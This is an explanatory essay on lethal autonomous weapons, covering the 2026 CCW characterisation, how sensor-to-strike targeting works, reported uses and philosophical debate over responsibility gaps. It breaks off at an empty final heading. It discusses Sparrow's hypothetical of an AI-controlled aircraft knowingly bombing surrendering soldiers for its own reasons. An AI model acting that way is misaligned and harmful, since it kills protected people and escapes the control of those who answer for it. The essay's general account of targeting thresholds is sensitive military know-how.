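# Lethal autonomous weapons and whether a model can meaningfully decide to take human life

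## What an autonomous weapon is and how it selects a target

Lethal autonomous weapon systems are weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without a human operator intervening. After a person activates the weapon, its sensor readings and software determine which object or person it strikes, and when. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots. Most of the systems now in dispute are drones, and some of the oldest are guns on warships. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other arms. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus.

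Much of the public argument is about who makes the decision to kill. Humanitarian organisations hold that this decision, and the responsibility for it, must stay with humans, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots' as fears over* (2026), a public-radio report on the November talks. To judge whether an autonomous weapon takes over that decision, we need to know what happens between activation and impact, and how much people had already decided by then.

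### Three definitions

For most of those years the states had no common definition. On the night of 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted one in its final report, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed that all 128 parties had joined the consensus. The definition is formally a "characterisation", which creates no legal obligations by itself.

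The core of the definition dates back to a December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Roughly, identifying means establishing what kind of thing an object is, selecting means settling on that object for attack, and engaging means applying force. On 3 September, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates to leave the paragraph alone because it "might also still change", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. His statement the following evening, shortly before adoption, is the clearest guide to the adopted version. It is recorded in a United Nations transcript that was produced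 by speech-recognition software and is not an official record.

According to the chair, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not count; delegations had proposed wording along those lines, but the group did not adopt it. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon outside the characterisation by calling it defensive, and a gun with an automatic mode stays inside it even if its crew nearly always fires it by hand. In den Bosch later told the committee preparing the review conference that the group had wanted a characterisation that would last, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript.

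The other main choice is whether a system still counts as an autonomous weapon when a human operator sets the target parameters in advance. Under the December draft, it does. Without such a clause, almost no system would qualify, because someone always sets some parameters. A government could program a drone to search for tanks and then claim that a person had selected the target.

The chair distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a category or class. A specific group is one that the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation that they identified. Within a category or class, the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage, and a weapon that works this way remains inside the characterisation. For example, "those six tanks at the crossroads" would be a group, while "any tank in this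 valley" would be a class. This implies that a weapon able to attack only the six tanks falls outside the characterisation, although the chair did not say so.

Delegates also argued over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records one objection, that lethality is an effect, not a characteristic of a weapon, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. The chair kept the word, but under the December draft a system that can be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy a radar, is still a lethal autonomous weapon system. Meeting the characterisation does not make a weapon unlawful, because the draft prohibited only weapons and uses that break the law of war.

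The United States has an older definition. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive expressly includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, so a weapon can still be autonomous when officials say that a person remains "on the loop".

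The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons by how they work. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the Geneva group, describes them as weapons that, once activated, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The weapon is triggered when something in its surroundings matches a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target. According to the ICRC, the user therefore chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time or place of the strike. This is the most useful of the three definitions for understanding what is at stake because it identifies the choices the user gives up.

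The three definitions are similar, but some national definitions differ greatly from them. France has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a determined framework, which almost no existing weapon can do. It renounces such weapons and permits what it calls partially autonomous ones. A state with such a narrow definition can support a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons while giving up very little.

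### From sensor to strike

Suppose an army sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a stretch of countryside. The drone's camera or thermal imager delivers a stream of pictures. Other weapons carry radar or a radio receiver. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) lists heat, movement, shape and speed among the characteristics the sensors detect. Software then compares the readings with the target profile.

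A ship's gun may need only a rule written by an engineer, such as selecting any object on the radar that is approaching faster than a certain speed and on course to hit the ship. This requires no machine learning, and *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) correctly points out that not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence. Many newer drones instead carry a perception model, which its makers trained on a large number of images that people had labelled "tank", "truck", "car" and so on, until its outputs agreed with the labels. For each new picture, the model outputs an object's position in the frame, its class, and a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1.

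A score of 0.9 for "tank" means that a patch of the image closely matches the patterns that went with that label in training. It means a 90% chance of a tank only if tests on similar scenes have shown that the model is right nine times out of ten at that score. Snow, smoke or an unfamiliar make of tractor can make the model wrong more often without lowering its scores. The model can also use only the labels its makers gave it, so if "tractor" is not among them, it will classify a tractor as something else or as background.

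The software then counts the object as a match if its score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the weapon miss fewer tanks but strike more tractors, and raising it does the reverse. If the model is imperfect, no threshold eliminates both errors. The person who sets the threshold therefore has to judge which error is worse and by how much, possibly in an office months before the attack.

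After a match, the software tracks the object by linking detections from one frame to the next, so that the tank in this frame counts as the same tank as in the last. Tracking can fail when the tank passes behind a building or close to another vehicle, and the weapon may then follow the wrong vehicle. If several objects match, a priority rule determines which one the weapon engages first. If the remaining conditions hold, for example that the object is still inside the permitted area and the permitted time has not run out, the weapon fires, releases its payload or flies into the target.

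People settle most of a weapon's target selection beforehand. They choose the sensor, the object classes, the training images, the threshold, the priority rule, the area and the duration, and they decide to launch. They leave open which object will be struck, when and where. The range of possibilities may be tiny, as with one missile in an empty sky, or very large, as with a weapon that spends hours over a city. If the weapon uses a perception model, nobody has written down its target profile. Engineers supplied examples, and the profile is whatever pattern the model learned from them. That pattern may include features no one intended, such as the mud in which tanks tend to stand.

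The profile is also fixed at launch, while the things it describes can keep changing. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank or warship, by contrast, is a military objective by its nature and stays one, so a weapon that attacks only such objects is much less likely to hit something the law protects. The problem is worse when the targets are people. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that she doubts whether autonomous weapons can tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender.

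### The rules that apply to every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already covers these weapons, and three of its rules come up throughout the debate. *Distinction* allows a party to attack only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians.

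Of the three rules, only distinction resembles a classification task. Proportionality requires comparing two different kinds of forecast, expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage, and a classifier's confidence that an object is a tank does not inform that comparison. Precautions include calling off an attack if the facts turn out to differ from what was expected. The GGE on LAWS wrote in its December draft that IHL imposes its obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The people who activate an autonomous weapon therefore have to satisfy all three rules in advance, for a strike whose exact target, time and place they do not know. They do this by limiting the weapon's targets, area and duration of operation, and these limits are part of what the Geneva talks call human judgement and control.

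### Where language models come in

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, including summaries, answers, plans and lists of options. A perception model instead turns sensor readings into classes and scores many times a second, and can be small enough to run on a computer inside a drone. A language model can discuss proportionality, which a perception model cannot, but it is usually far too large to fit into a munition.

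Armed forces use language models, so far mainly for planning and for decision support, meaning software that recommends targets or actions to a person who is meant to make the choice. The US military kept using Claude, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, during its war on Iran in 2026. Other kinds of AI also do this work, which has grown fast. In *‘A moral red line’?*, an AFP report published by Arab News, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy pointed to target generation in the Iran war, where the Americans engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. He called the Geneva agenda "very narrow" for leaving such systems out.

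People who ask whether "an AI" can decide to kill may mean either kind of program, and what is true of one is often false of the other. The model whose output most directly leads to firing is usually the one that doesn't process text or make plans, and only assigns objects one of a few dozen labels.

### Five hard cases

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that anti-personnel mines are, in one sense, autonomous weapons, since a footstep is enough to set them off. They fit the ICRC's definition well enough, because a person arms the mine, its surroundings trigger it, and the target profile is a certain weight on a plate. They fit the CCW wording less well, because a pressure plate can hardly be said to identify anything. The US directive excludes mines, and the CCW regulates them in a separate protocol. The December draft also left open whether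 to exclude certain types of systems. Mines still matter to the argument because they show that a weapon can kill without anyone choosing the victim and without any intelligence, so whether a person chooses the victim and whether the weapon is intelligent need separate treatment.

Navies have used radar-guided close-in defence guns on ships since the 1970s. The American Phalanx is one example. In automatic mode, the gun detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft using criteria set by the crew, because a human would often be too slow. All three definitions cover it. Under the chair's reading, it counts even though its purpose is defensive and a sailor can switch it off. Anyone who wants to prohibit autonomous weapons as such has to explain what should happen to these guns, and hardly anybody proposes to scrap them.

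A radar-seeking loitering munition (Israel's Harpy is the standard example) circles over an area until it detects the emissions of a hostile radar, then dives into the source. The crew chooses the area and the class of target, radars that emit a certain kind of signal, but not the specific radar. By the chair's distinction, the munition falls within the characterisation, although it contains nothing that a computer scientist today would call AI.

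Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator in the last stretch of flight. Some drones therefore let the operator mark a vehicle on the screen, and software then follows the vehicle and steers into it. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target and the software only tracks it. US policy would call it semi-autonomous. But the classification depends on what the drone can do, not on how it is used in a particular attack. If the same software can select a new target after losing the marked one, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The two drones may differ only by a few lines of code or a menu setting.

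A program that sifts phone records and drone footage and lists suspected fighters applies no force, so no definition counts it as an autonomous weapon. A person reads the list and orders the strike. If that person approves each name in a few seconds, the program may do more to determine who dies than a ship's automatic gun does. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked what supervision would ensure that operators exercise their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp the machine's recommendations. The definitions don't answer her question, because they classify weapons by what the hardware and software can do after activation, not by how carefully a person thought beforehand.

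### What is known about actual use

Reports seem to contradict each other on how widely these weapons are used. In September 2026, AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, published by Citizen Digital, that countries were already using weapons that can select targets and apply force without human intervention. In November, AFP described the weapons under discussion in Geneva as not yet in widespread use, though analysts had noted that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and the United States had deployed them in Iran. WGCU reported the same month that humans still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and that some experts thought the world was months away from weapons that choose their own targets.

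Clear definitions resolve part of the disagreement. Weapons with confirmed autonomy have existed for decades, including ships' guns, systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming rockets, and missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome. In 2021 the ICRC described the typical use of autonomous weapons as highly constrained, mostly against certain military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. No government seriously disputes that description of the older systems. It remains unproven how often, if at all, weapons have selected human targets, or any targets in areas with civilians, on their own.

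In June 2026, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers on the battlefield two years earlier. By this account, the attack involved ten drones and killed "a couple" of Russians. Nobody has independently confirmed it, and people who sell drones have an interest in making such claims. A reported drone attack in Libya in 2020 is also disputed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to "growing reports" of deployment, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

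The best-documented claim concerns a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's account of a *New York Times* investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then selected the specific target, apparently propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and found a commercial Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. This physical evidence is stronger than a manufacturer's claims, but it comes largely from one side in the war.

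Even taken at face value, the case is hard to classify. If the operators picked the station as their target and the software only chose the point of impact, a person selected the target in the ordinary sense. If they sent the drone to the neighbourhood with a profile for fuel tanks, they picked a class of target and the software picked the particular one. The wreckage could show that the drone was able to select a target, which is enough to make it an autonomous weapon under the CCW characterisation. But a recovered computer may not show whether a person or the software selected the target on 6 July. Armies know more about their own strikes than they publish, and A News notes that public information often fails to establish how far humans were involved in an individual attack.

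## Whether a machine decides, and who answers for the deaths

To say that an autonomous weapon "decides" to kill can mean any of four things. People arguing about blame often go wrong by switching from one meaning to another.

### Four senses of "decide"

In the weakest sense, a thing decides between two outcomes *causally*, by making the difference between them. A coin toss decides which team kicks off, and a landmine decides which of two walkers dies.

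A thing decides *by rule* if it checks a case against a criterion and acts on the result. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, calls this a thin sense of the word and compares it to a driverless car deciding to stop when a light is about to turn red. Every weapon with a target profile decides by rule, even if the profile is learned.

To decide *for reasons*, a person or machine must also weigh the considerations for and against an act, and would have acted differently if the balance had been different. A pilot who holds fire because a school bus has pulled up beside the tank decides for reasons. A classifier that outputs 0.9 for "tank" does not weigh the bus as a reason to hold fire, although engineers could add a separate rule about buses. Deciding for reasons may also require moral understanding, but that is a separate question.

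Finally, someone decides *accountably* if other people can demand a justification from them and can blame or punish them if they have none. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026), a philosophical paper about language models, argues that accountability is a position within a human practice rather than a capability, and that others can challenge and sanction whoever holds it. If this is right, no test of a model's abilities could show that the model is accountable, and making it more capable would not bring it closer to being accountable. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

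These senses are also distinct in ordinary life. A six-year-old decides for reasons but isn't fully accountable. A minister is accountable for a benefits rule even when a clerk applies it to a family the minister has never heard of.

### One strike under four arrangements

Suppose a drone hits a truck on a country road and kills the driver. The army wanted to stop ammunition from reaching a bridge, but the driver was a farmer carrying fertiliser. The army could have arranged this strike in at least four ways.

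| Arrangement | Who decides causally that this truck is the one | Who applies the rule | Who weighs reasons | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator picks the truck on a screen, and software steers the drone into it | The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator, and whoever ordered the attack |
| A program recommends the truck, and an operator approves | The program and the operator together | The program | The operator, given time to do more than click | The operator, and whoever set up the procedure |
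| An officer sets a profile (military trucks) and an area (ten kilometres of road for two hours) | The weapon, within the officer's limits | The weapon | The officer, about trucks of this kind on this road; nobody, about this truck | The officer, for releasing the weapon; the makers, for careless work |
| A planning model turns the order "cut off the bridge" into a profile and an area, and an officer launches the weapon | The planning model and the weapon | The weapon | The officer, about launching; philosophers disagree about the model | The officer, for adopting the plan; the makers, for careless work |

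When the officer sets a profile and an area and the weapon applies them as a rule, neither weighs the reasons for killing this particular driver. Artillery fire on a crossroads also kills people without anyone weighing the reasons for killing each of them, but autonomous weapons extend this to attacks that look much more selective than shelling.

Having a person approve a machine's recommendation may be less safe than it looks, and it doesn't settle who is responsible if the recommendation is wrong. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), the central paper in this debate, discusses a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marking friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but bases it on the computer's classification. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is responsible for the death if the icon is wrong.

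The planning model is a language model, so if the officer asks why it chose military trucks, it will produce a fluent explanation. On Fenoglio's account, that explanation gives the officer something to assess but does not make the model accountable for the choice. If the officer launches without reading the plan, nobody accountable has weighed any reason more specific than "cut off the bridge".

People readily see autonomous weapons as agents. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), an article on criminal law, cites a study in which military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. The study is evidence of how people perceive these weapons, but it doesn't establish whether the weapons have agency.

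### The view that the machine only executes human decisions

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks these weapons leave nobody responsible. The weapon either is or is not an agent in the morally relevant sense, which means being able to guide itself by moral reasons and bear responsibility.

If an autonomous weapon is not an agent, the people in the causal chain are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment malfunction. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, so reprogramming it or sending it to war could be a serious wrong. Neither case leaves a gap in responsibility.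 *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the longer article that Robillard's essay summarises, calls it incoherent to imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them.

Robillard believes that the weapon isn't an agent. He sees no moral difference between collective decision procedures that take the form of software and those that take the form of an office building full of workers. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly describes the weapons as executing targeting decisions that their programmers made. Robillard also thinks that talk of a responsibility gap is harmful because it encourages designers and officers to stop asking what they did wrong.

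The usual reply is that the behaviour of a learning system isn't its makers' decision. A reader's comment below Robillard's essay explains that engineers first program a weapon to learn, then program it to fire depending on how the situation relates to what it has learned. Many people therefore contribute to the outcome, each with only a slight connection to it. Even if someone is responsible in principle, it may be impossible in practice to say who, or how much. Robillard concedes that learning algorithms might one day make a weapon's decisions truly its own, but he insists that the weapon would then be a full agent.

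Machine learning does weaken the claim that a weapon executes human decisions, because a learned profile may include features that nobody chose. But that doesn't mean the weapon chose those features for reasons. People still trained, tested and released the weapon, and they can answer for how they did it. Robillard is therefore right that responsibility leads back to people, though it may be spread across many people and many choices that each look minor.

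His dilemma also assumes that an agent is either fully responsible or not an agent at all. Children are the obvious counterexample.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine does this knowingly, not through a targeting error, and it has reasons. Perhaps it judges that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants revenge for destroyed robots. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

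The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fighting a just war requires that there is someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it does.
3. The officer who orders its use is not responsible either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

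Sparrow supports the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He writes that the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths, because otherwise we treat them like vermin. Relatives also have a right to know who did the killing and why, and the laws of war lose force if nobody can identify the people who break them. Sparrow allows for accidents. He objects only to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

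There are two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer seems a better candidate for blame, since we hold gunners responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

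The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. Dismantling the aircraft would count as punishment only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. A machine that met Sparrow's condition would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

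Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers explains how all of this can be true. A child with a rifle makes real choices, so the commander doesn't fully control what the child does. Yet the child doesn't grasp the full moral meaning of killing and is not a fit object of punishment. Some agents therefore fall into a category between tools and responsible adults, and their acts belong neither to their masters nor fully to themselves. Sparrow expects machines to enter this category and doubts that they will go on to become fully responsible. He notes that people like to deny the category exists by treating everything as either a tool or a person, as Robillard did ten years later.

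Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its reputation suggests. He grants that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons, so the argument does not apply to the radar-seeking munition or the ship's gun. It probably does not apply to a drone with a perception model either, since the drone has no beliefs about prisoners and no wish for revenge. The argument applies only to a machine that decides for reasons without being accountable, and a planning model more plausibly fits that description than anything inside a munition.

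### Must someone be to blame for every death?

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the child-soldier comparison against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa and armed them. People readily hold him and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone not competent to use it is at least negligent and therefore responsible for what follows, just as a person who hands car keys to an unsupervised learner is responsible for the crash. Simpson and Müller accept that immature agents sometimes leave a real gap in responsibility. When two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, nobody was fully responsible, assuming that the killers' parents could not have foreseen it. In war, however, there is always an adult who armed the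 child and is responsible for the deaths.

This works well against careless deployment, but it doesn't cover a state that tests its weapon thoroughly, deploys it with care and still kills a farmer. For that case they borrow from engineering the idea of a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability morally or legally required of a system, given its value and the consequences of failure. If a bridge designed for five-tonne vehicles collapses under a seven-tonne truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if a once-in-300-years rain sweeps away a sound bridge, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build a stronger one.

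Simpson and Müller grant that autonomous weapons could cause some deaths for which nobody is blameworthy, but they deny that this alone makes the weapons wrong. They compare the weapons to a malaria drug. If regulators accept that one in 1,000 patients will hallucinate after taking the drug, a single hallucinating patient doesn't prove it defective, and the company may owe that patient compensation without deserving blame. In the same way, a weapon that struck one non-combatant for every 100 combatants might, in principle, be acceptable.

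For Simpson and Müller, the test is whether the risk is fair. They start from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, which makes 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. That leaves only 11 expected deaths (1 + 10), but it exposes a million people to five times their original risk for the benefit of others, which looks unjust. Simpson and Müller add a third policy that removes the risk for half the population and cuts it to 1 in 1 million for the other half. It leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody worse off.

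Autonomous weapons could resemble this last policy. The attacker's soldiers stay at home and bear no risk, while civilians on the other side bear some, though less than they would from a human army. A civilian's risk of unjust death from a force with autonomous weapons must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and it must be as low as technology allows. Splitting the risk equally would be fairer still, but no technology can remove the civilians from the battlefield along with the soldiers.

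The argument is weakest where it compares *r*₂ with *r*₁. A weapon can make fewer mistakes per strike and still expose civilians to more risk if the army uses it more often. Suppose human pilots kill two civilians per 100 strikes and the weapon kills one. If the army now carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from two to three. Simpson and Müller concede that such weapons might make it too easy to go to war, but they treat this as a separate objection, when it looks more like part of the same calculation. Their policy, "Regulate; don't ban", also depends on an inspector who can test the weapon and refuse to license it, and few armies have let outsiders do that.

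Still, Sparrow's first premise now looks weaker. If he means that someone must be *blameworthy* for every wrongful death, existing warfare constantly fails to meet that requirement. The premise is much more plausible if he means that someone must be *answerable*, but then an officer may be able to satisfy it.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich gives this answer. He grants that responsibility requires control, and he defines control quite strictly. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise.

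An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls the bombing, in the sense that it would still happen if the situation were slightly different. An officer who orders the weapon to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets doesn't control in this sense whether it bombs a given truck, since in a slightly different situation it would have picked another truck or none. But the officer does control whether there is any chance of a strike. Himmelreich calls the strike on the truck a *particular outcome*, and the possibility that the weapon may strike something or nothing a *probabilistic outcome*. On his view, the officer is responsible for taking the risk.

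He supports this with two cases. In the first, a killer operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer didn't control which captive died, but nobody would excuse him for that. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save a climber, and the climber and one ranger die. She has to explain her decision, and perhaps apologise, even if she did nothing blameworthy. A commander can be answerable in the same way. The commander can't plead ignorance either, because everybody knows that targeting mistakes happen, and tests before deployment should show how often.

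The reply succeeds against the claim that the commander controls nothing relevant, but it is less satisfying about the victim. "The weapon may strike something or nothing" fits a careful patrol over empty desert as well as a reckless one over a market town, so control over that outcome doesn't determine how serious the officer's responsibility is. That depends on the size of the risk and the officer's grounds for taking it. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a death can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took. The surrendering soldiers' families would also learn that an officer is responsible for a risk, and Sparrow may say that they were owed an answer about a killing, but relatives of people killed by artillery fire rarely learn more than these families would.

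### Command responsibility and intent

Moral responsibility isn't enough to convict a commander of a crime, so lawyers often turn to *command responsibility*, the doctrine that a superior can be criminally liable for crimes by subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains one version. According to Spadaro, every version requires that there was a relationship between superior and subordinate, that the superior knew (or, roughly, had reason to know) of the crimes, and that the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

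She argues that an autonomous weapon can't take the subordinate's place. The doctrine assumes that the superior can discipline subordinates or hand them over for prosecution, and nobody can do either to a drone. Officers can withdraw an autonomous weapon or confine it to an area, but they can do the same with a howitzer, and that doesn't make it a subordinate. Some legal systems convict companies, which also lack minds, but a fine or a lost licence hurts the people behind a company. Reprogramming a weapon has no comparable effect.

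The doctrine also requires an underlying crime, and crimes have a mental element (*mens rea*). Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if someone intentionally directs the attack against them. A machine does not form intent in the legal sense. According to Spadaro, the legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias think the doctrine could still apply. They reason that a commander can be liable even when a subordinate has an excuse such as insanity, so the outward act of killing civilians might be enough. Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for beings who can normally form intent, and a machine never can.

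The officer may lack intent as well. The officer in the truck example wanted to stop ammunition and believed the profile was sound. That is not a war crime under the Rome Statute, even if the officer should have tested the profile more carefully. Responsibility is clear when an officer wants civilians dead and uses the weapon to kill them, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long had doctrines for people who direct the acts of others to wicked ends. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for some attacks on civilians, and under that standard an officer who ignored known failures could be guilty. But Spadaro thinks that punishing officers for results they could not predict would undermine the moral legitimacy of criminal law. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, says the person who activates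 the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but that the worry about a responsibility gap is strongest where the machine behaves unpredictably.

Himmelreich's definition helps show how much of this gap is due to autonomy. He counts a death as falling into a responsibility gap only if a merely minimal agent, one that can act but cannot be responsible, caused it, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A human pilot who mistook the farmer's truck for a military one in good faith would not be a war criminal, so autonomy adds no gap in criminal responsibility in that case. In the case of the surrendering column, a pilot who saw the white flags and fired would be guilty, but if a drone with no category for white flags fires, nobody is guilty of that act. Autonomy therefore creates a new gap when a machine lacks a perception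 or a scruple that the law assumes a person has. The person who sent the drone where surrender was likely may still be at fault, but for a different and usually lesser wrong.

Command responsibility still clearly applies when the subordinate is a person. If an operator, programmer or developer commits a crime with such a weapon, a superior who knew and did nothing can be liable in the normal way.

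### "Cannot be transferred to machines"

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS states that responsibility and accountability for decisions about these weapons "cannot be transferred to machines". States, parties to armed conflict and individuals therefore remain responsible at all times, "in accordance with applicable international law".

The clause bars governments from claiming that the weapon is responsible and nobody else has to answer. Sparrow would agree, since this is his fourth premise. But he also asked whether any *person* can fairly be blamed, and the clause doesn't settle that. It refers back to existing law, and existing criminal law requires a mental element that the officer may not have had, so there may still be no individual who is guilty, even though the clause forbids that gap in responsibility.

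Other parts of the draft partly close the gap. States must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and must have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. But the draft uses only "should" for the measures that would make it fair to blame an officer: controls that people can understand, guidance, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. A state could follow the mandatory parts, ignore the recommendations and punish an officer who had no real means of knowing how the weapon would behave, which is the injustice Sparrow warned of.

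States can also pay compensation. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for violations by its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty, so the farmer's family can claim against the state if the strike broke the law. If the strike was an honest and careful mistake, they may be owed nothing, as with a mistaken strike by a human pilot.

Some philosophers suggest that a senior officer or minister could agree beforehand to answer for everything a weapon does. This partly meets Sparrow's fairness objection, because a volunteer can hardly complain of being singled out. Such an agreement works for apologies, resignations and compensation, but it can't establish criminal intent. An official who signs one for thousands of drones may also know little about any of them.

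In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) analyses the problem in terms of collective responsibility and the design of institutions. He would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop but accept some human-supervised weapons under restrictive conditions. Collective responsibility suits the truck case, where one team chose the training images, another set the threshold and an officer drew the area on a map, but it also makes it easy for each of them to blame the others. An army can prevent that only by assigning duties before the launch, so that one named person must justify the profile, another the test results and a third the decision to use the weapon on that road.

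## Whether a model understands what it is to kill

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object even if a named officer justified every profile, test and launch, because they believe the system selecting the target does not understand what death is. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue that killing is morally meaningful only for humans and that a machine cannot understand this meaning. In their view, a machine has no experiences of its own to draw on, is not sensitive to vulnerability, and has no conception of the value of life or the horrors of a violent death.

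The argument runs like this:

1. A decision to kill is acceptable only if whoever or whatever makes it grasps what will be lost.
2. A model does not grasp this.
3. A model therefore may not make such a decision.

Schwarz and Renic are answering the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. Like Robillard, Heller treats the weapon as carrying out human decisions, and he objects that critics imagine it deciding much as a human would. Schwarz and Renic reply that their argument doesn't depend on this. They worry that a machine is taking over a role that used to rest on human judgement, whether or not what the machine does counts as a "decision". Their argument requires only that the weapon decides by rule, in the sense used earlier, so it covers a drone's perception model as well as a planning model.

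It is also more reasonable for the argument to require that the decider be *able* to grasp what killing means than to require soldiers to contemplate the value of life before each shot, which hardly any do. In *LAWS and the Law*, an article from the US military academy at West Point, Schieman (2024) notes that soldiers who break the law of war were, with rare exceptions, able to understand what it required of them. He thinks this ability matters morally even when a soldier uses it badly.

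Someone can accept that models don't understand death and still deny that they need to. So it helps to ask what understanding death would involve, and whether models have that understanding, before asking whether it matters.

### Words and the world

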